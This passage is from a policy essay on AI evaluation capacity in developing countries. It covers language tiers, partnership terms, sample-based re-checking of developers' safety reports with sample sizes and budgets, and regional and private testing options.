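A developer can still have an English-speaking expert read a translation, and can limit leaks by translating with its own model. But a translation doesn't give the expert the baseline or information about what anyone can buy in Kano without a licence. The invitation therefore shows that state evaluators have something scarce to offer, though only in a narrow field.

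Developing countries may be the least able to do this work. A poor country's institute is unlikely to have secure rooms or vetted staff, and export controls could stop an American developer from showing it the test. An institute that wrote its own questions would avoid part of the export-control problem. Britain and South Korea are better equipped, and they could hire Hausa-speaking scientists in the diaspora.

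#### Three tiers of languages

Nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting them into tiers. Developers would run full tests in high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, the variety of scripts and language families, and the available data. A middle tier would get basic tests. For low-resource languages, developers would set a minimum safety floor and fund some research. The Forum wants tests of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards to cover more languages, because an attacker can use any language, however few people speak it.

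The Forum doesn't assign languages to tiers or specify the minimum tests. By its criteria, Hindi would probably get full tests, and Kamba, spoken in Kenya, might get only the minimum. That ranking makes sense for preventing attacks, but a health ministry would care more about how many patients speak only each language. A government that adopted the developers' tiers would therefore be testing for the developers' concerns.

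### Influence or free labour?

In a short brief on methods, the Frontier Model Forum asks state evaluators for experts and secure facilities, but it doesn't promise them payment, early access to models or the right to publish. Such briefs don't usually include contract terms, so the omission doesn't mean that developers would refuse. A government should still settle these terms before it writes any prompts.

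A study of AI for fetal ultrasound shows how a partnership can go wrong. According to Adan and colleagues, hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied scans to the Barcelona-led test. Ten African clinicians and researchers became co-authors for collecting the images, but no African institution designed the test or analysed the results. The hospitals lacked the specialist staff and the authority to design the test. More computing credits would not have helped, since the whole study ran on one consumer-grade graphics chip.

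Adan and colleagues turn this into conditions for joint testing:

- Each participant leads at least one category of harm, including how to score it.
- Each participant gets the models and computing power directly.
- The terms are in writing and last for several years.
- The tests reflect local risks, and someone checks the AI judges in each language.
- Participants may publish separately and keep using the tests they helped to build.

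Kenya's part in the agent test met none of these in full. It didn't set the scoring even for its own fraud tasks.

The labour that an institute gives away is worth little money. At ten minutes a prompt, 300 prompts take 50 hours, which cost $1,000 at the earlier assumed rate of $20 an hour, or $10,000 for an expert at $200 an hour. No developer would grant much influence to save $10,000. But if the country has only two such experts, those 50 hours come out of the institute's own testing, and the developer may be unable to find other experts at any price. The institute therefore has a reason to ask for access and publication rights before it asks for a fee.

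Payment could come from a shared fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum bring the first developers together and put in the first money.

### Re-checking a sample

Developers accept in principle that outsiders may check their results. Frontier Model Forum (2025), a technical report on outside assessments, describes them as a way to confirm companies' own evaluations and claims. The difficulty for a small government is the volume of results to check.

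Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and the law requires them to test every model in ten languages with 700 prompts per language. That is 200 language tests and 140,000 answers a year. If a government body repeated all the tests, with two graders each spending three minutes on every answer, grading would take 14,000 hours. A team of ten, each working 1,600 hours a year, would have 2,000 hours left for all its other work.

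#### How many prompts are enough?

If a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance that it passes all of *n* random prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester therefore needs about 3/*p* prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. Detecting a failure rate of 5 per cent takes 59 prompts, 1 per cent takes 299 and one in a thousand takes 2,995. If a model passes all 300 prompts in a test, its failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 1 per cent. This doesn't prove that the model is safe, because a 1 per cent failure rate on a million medical questions would still mean 10,000 bad answers.

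Checking a company's claim takes more than finding one failure, because the company has already reported some. Suppose it reports a failure rate of 2 per cent, but the true rate may be 5 per cent. In 300 new prompts of the same kind, a testing team would expect 6 failures if the report is right and 15 if the true rate is 5 per cent. If the team rejects the report when it finds 11 or more failures, it will wrongly reject an accurate report about 4 per cent of the time and catch the false one about 89 per cent of the time.

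The 300 prompts have to be in one language. If the team spread them over ten languages, it would have 30 in each, and it would miss a 5 per cent failure rate in any one of them about a fifth of the time. The prompts also have to differ in substance, because the team would learn little more from ten versions of one question than from asking it once.

#### The budget

After the companies report, the team could pick 40 of the 200 tests at random to repeat, much as Gujarat's re-checkers did, and run 300 secret prompts for each.

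| | Repeat every test | Re-check one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to grade | 140,000 | 12,000 |
| Grading time | 14,000 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Writing secret prompts | none | 1,000 hours |
| Contractors at $20 an hour | $280,000 | $44,000 |
| Ten staff at an assumed $30,000 each | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Total | $580,000 | $344,000 |

The writing time covers two sets of 300 prompts in each language, the second for repeating any test that suggests a false report. Even if every company reported accurately, 40 re-checks would produce one or two false alarms a year, which could ruin a new institute's reputation. Repeating each suspicious test before accusing anyone cuts false accusations to about one in 15 years, and the team still catches 79 per cent of the false reports it checks. Each repeat takes another 30 hours, which costs $600.

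If a developer misreported five of its 40 tests in a year, the team would have about a 58 per cent chance of catching at least one. That risk is serious for the developer only if the law punishes false reports.

Using the models would cost little. Dias reports that access to the commercial models in a large Stanford test of 30 models cost $38,001. That test sent more than 17 million queries in total, over a thousand times as many as this re-check. Even if newer models cost far more per answer, staff pay would remain the main expense.

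The weakness of this approach is that the team's results may not be comparable with the company's. If the team's prompts are harder, it will find a higher failure rate even if the company reported honestly. The law should require companies to hand over their prompts and grading guides, so that the team can write prompts of similar difficulty and re-run some of the originals.

Secret prompts don't stay secret for long either, because sending them to a developer's model puts them on the developer's servers, where its staff could read them and train the next model on them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends protecting test sets and replacing them regularly. It also warns that leaks are harder to detect across languages, because most multilingual tests are translations of older English ones that a model may already have seen. The team could reduce the problem by writing new prompts every year,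 which this budget allows, and by getting developers to agree not to keep them.

Re-checks cover only the subjects someone thought to test, so the team also needs reports of harm from clinics, schools and the public. According to Digital Watch, the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, a group of research organisations launched in February 2026, plans to classify harms to women as the basis for an incident database. Women threatened with fake images might report to such a group sooner than to a ministry. A state evaluator could collect reports from hospitals and companies, and exchange anonymous summaries with the network to decide what to test next.

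### National, regional or private?

Most developing countries cannot afford a national institute like Britain's. Dias gives 2025 budgets of $82 million for the American institute, $65 million for the British and $36.5 million for the Canadian. India's initial allocation for trust and safety was about $2 million, and Brazil's was about $7 million. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) puts the average institute's budget at only $10 million, but that is still far more than most poor countries would spend. The ten-person team above would cost about a sixth of India's allocation.

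A small country can also build on an existing office. Eswatini's standards authority opened an AI safety and standards centre on 27 October 2026 with AICE Africa, an AI research organisation based in Kenya. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026), the partners plan a laboratory that would test AI systems with African languages and conditions in mind. The centre will start with the authority's internal operations, and certification has to wait for validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation (formal recognition that an organisation is competent to certify). This is slow, but the authority already has a legal identity and experience certifying other things.

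#### Pooling across a region

Ten countries sharing the $344,000 team would pay about $34,000 each. Pooling makes most sense for shared languages and for dangerous fields, where a region may have only a few suitable experts. Orembo proposed an institute under the African Union. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) had earlier suggested using the Africa AI Council, which Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, had just initiated. The Council would first convene experts already working on the continent and then set up a permanent task force. Wiaterek and colleagues argued this would be faster and cheaper than waiting for national bodies, which can take two years or more to build. As national bodies matured, the task force would become a place to share methods.

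The Council's main purpose, though, is to develop Africa's AI industry, and Wiaterek and colleagues expect it to avoid heavy regulation. Testers it hosted might hesitate to publish a damaging result about a company the Council hoped to attract. The African Union has a broader mandate, but its member governments would first have to agree on a budget and a location.

Southeast Asia already has a regional body, the ASEAN AI Safety Network. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* dates the declaration to 26 October 2025 and describes the network as voluntary. Its secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Because the network is voluntary, it can share a good test but can't make members run it or act on the result.

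#### Research networks

A network of universities and civil society groups needs no treaty, and no single government can silence it. The Global South Network's other plans for its first year included multilingual benchmarks, guidelines for public purchasing, better evaluation methods and a study of AI tools for clinicians, according to Digital Watch. These projects suit a network because members can divide them up and everyone can use the results. A network would be a poor choice for re-checking companies every few months, because that takes a permanent staff and a legal right to companies' reports.

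Networks also compete for the same few people. At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, a founding partner, said that several AI safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate.

#### Buying tests from local firms

Dias, who interviewed 20 practitioners in Asia, Latin America and Africa, argues that many public agencies lack the resources to test AI themselves and that private assurance is therefore essential. Governments would support and oversee the firms, universities and civil society groups that do it. For public purchases, the state could write the requirements, approve several local firms and assign one to each product. The state would pay the firm so that the seller doesn't have to, which avoids the conflict of interest that spoiled Gujarat's audits.

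The certificate should name both the product and its use. In 2025 Singapore paired 17 companies that use AI with 16 testing specialists. The pilot showed that an error rate acceptable in a customer service chatbot could be far too high in a clinic.

There may be few local firms to hire. One practitioner told Dias that the companies buying assurance in the Global South are mainly those with international clients, who need it to satisfy foreign rules such as the EU's AI Act. Strict professional standards could also shut out local testers, many of whom came to the work by unusual routes and find international credentials hard to get. A government could start with one purchase, such as a chatbot for its clinics, and approve firms based on a trial test in the local language instead of a foreign certificate. Its own team would then re-check a sample of each firm's work.
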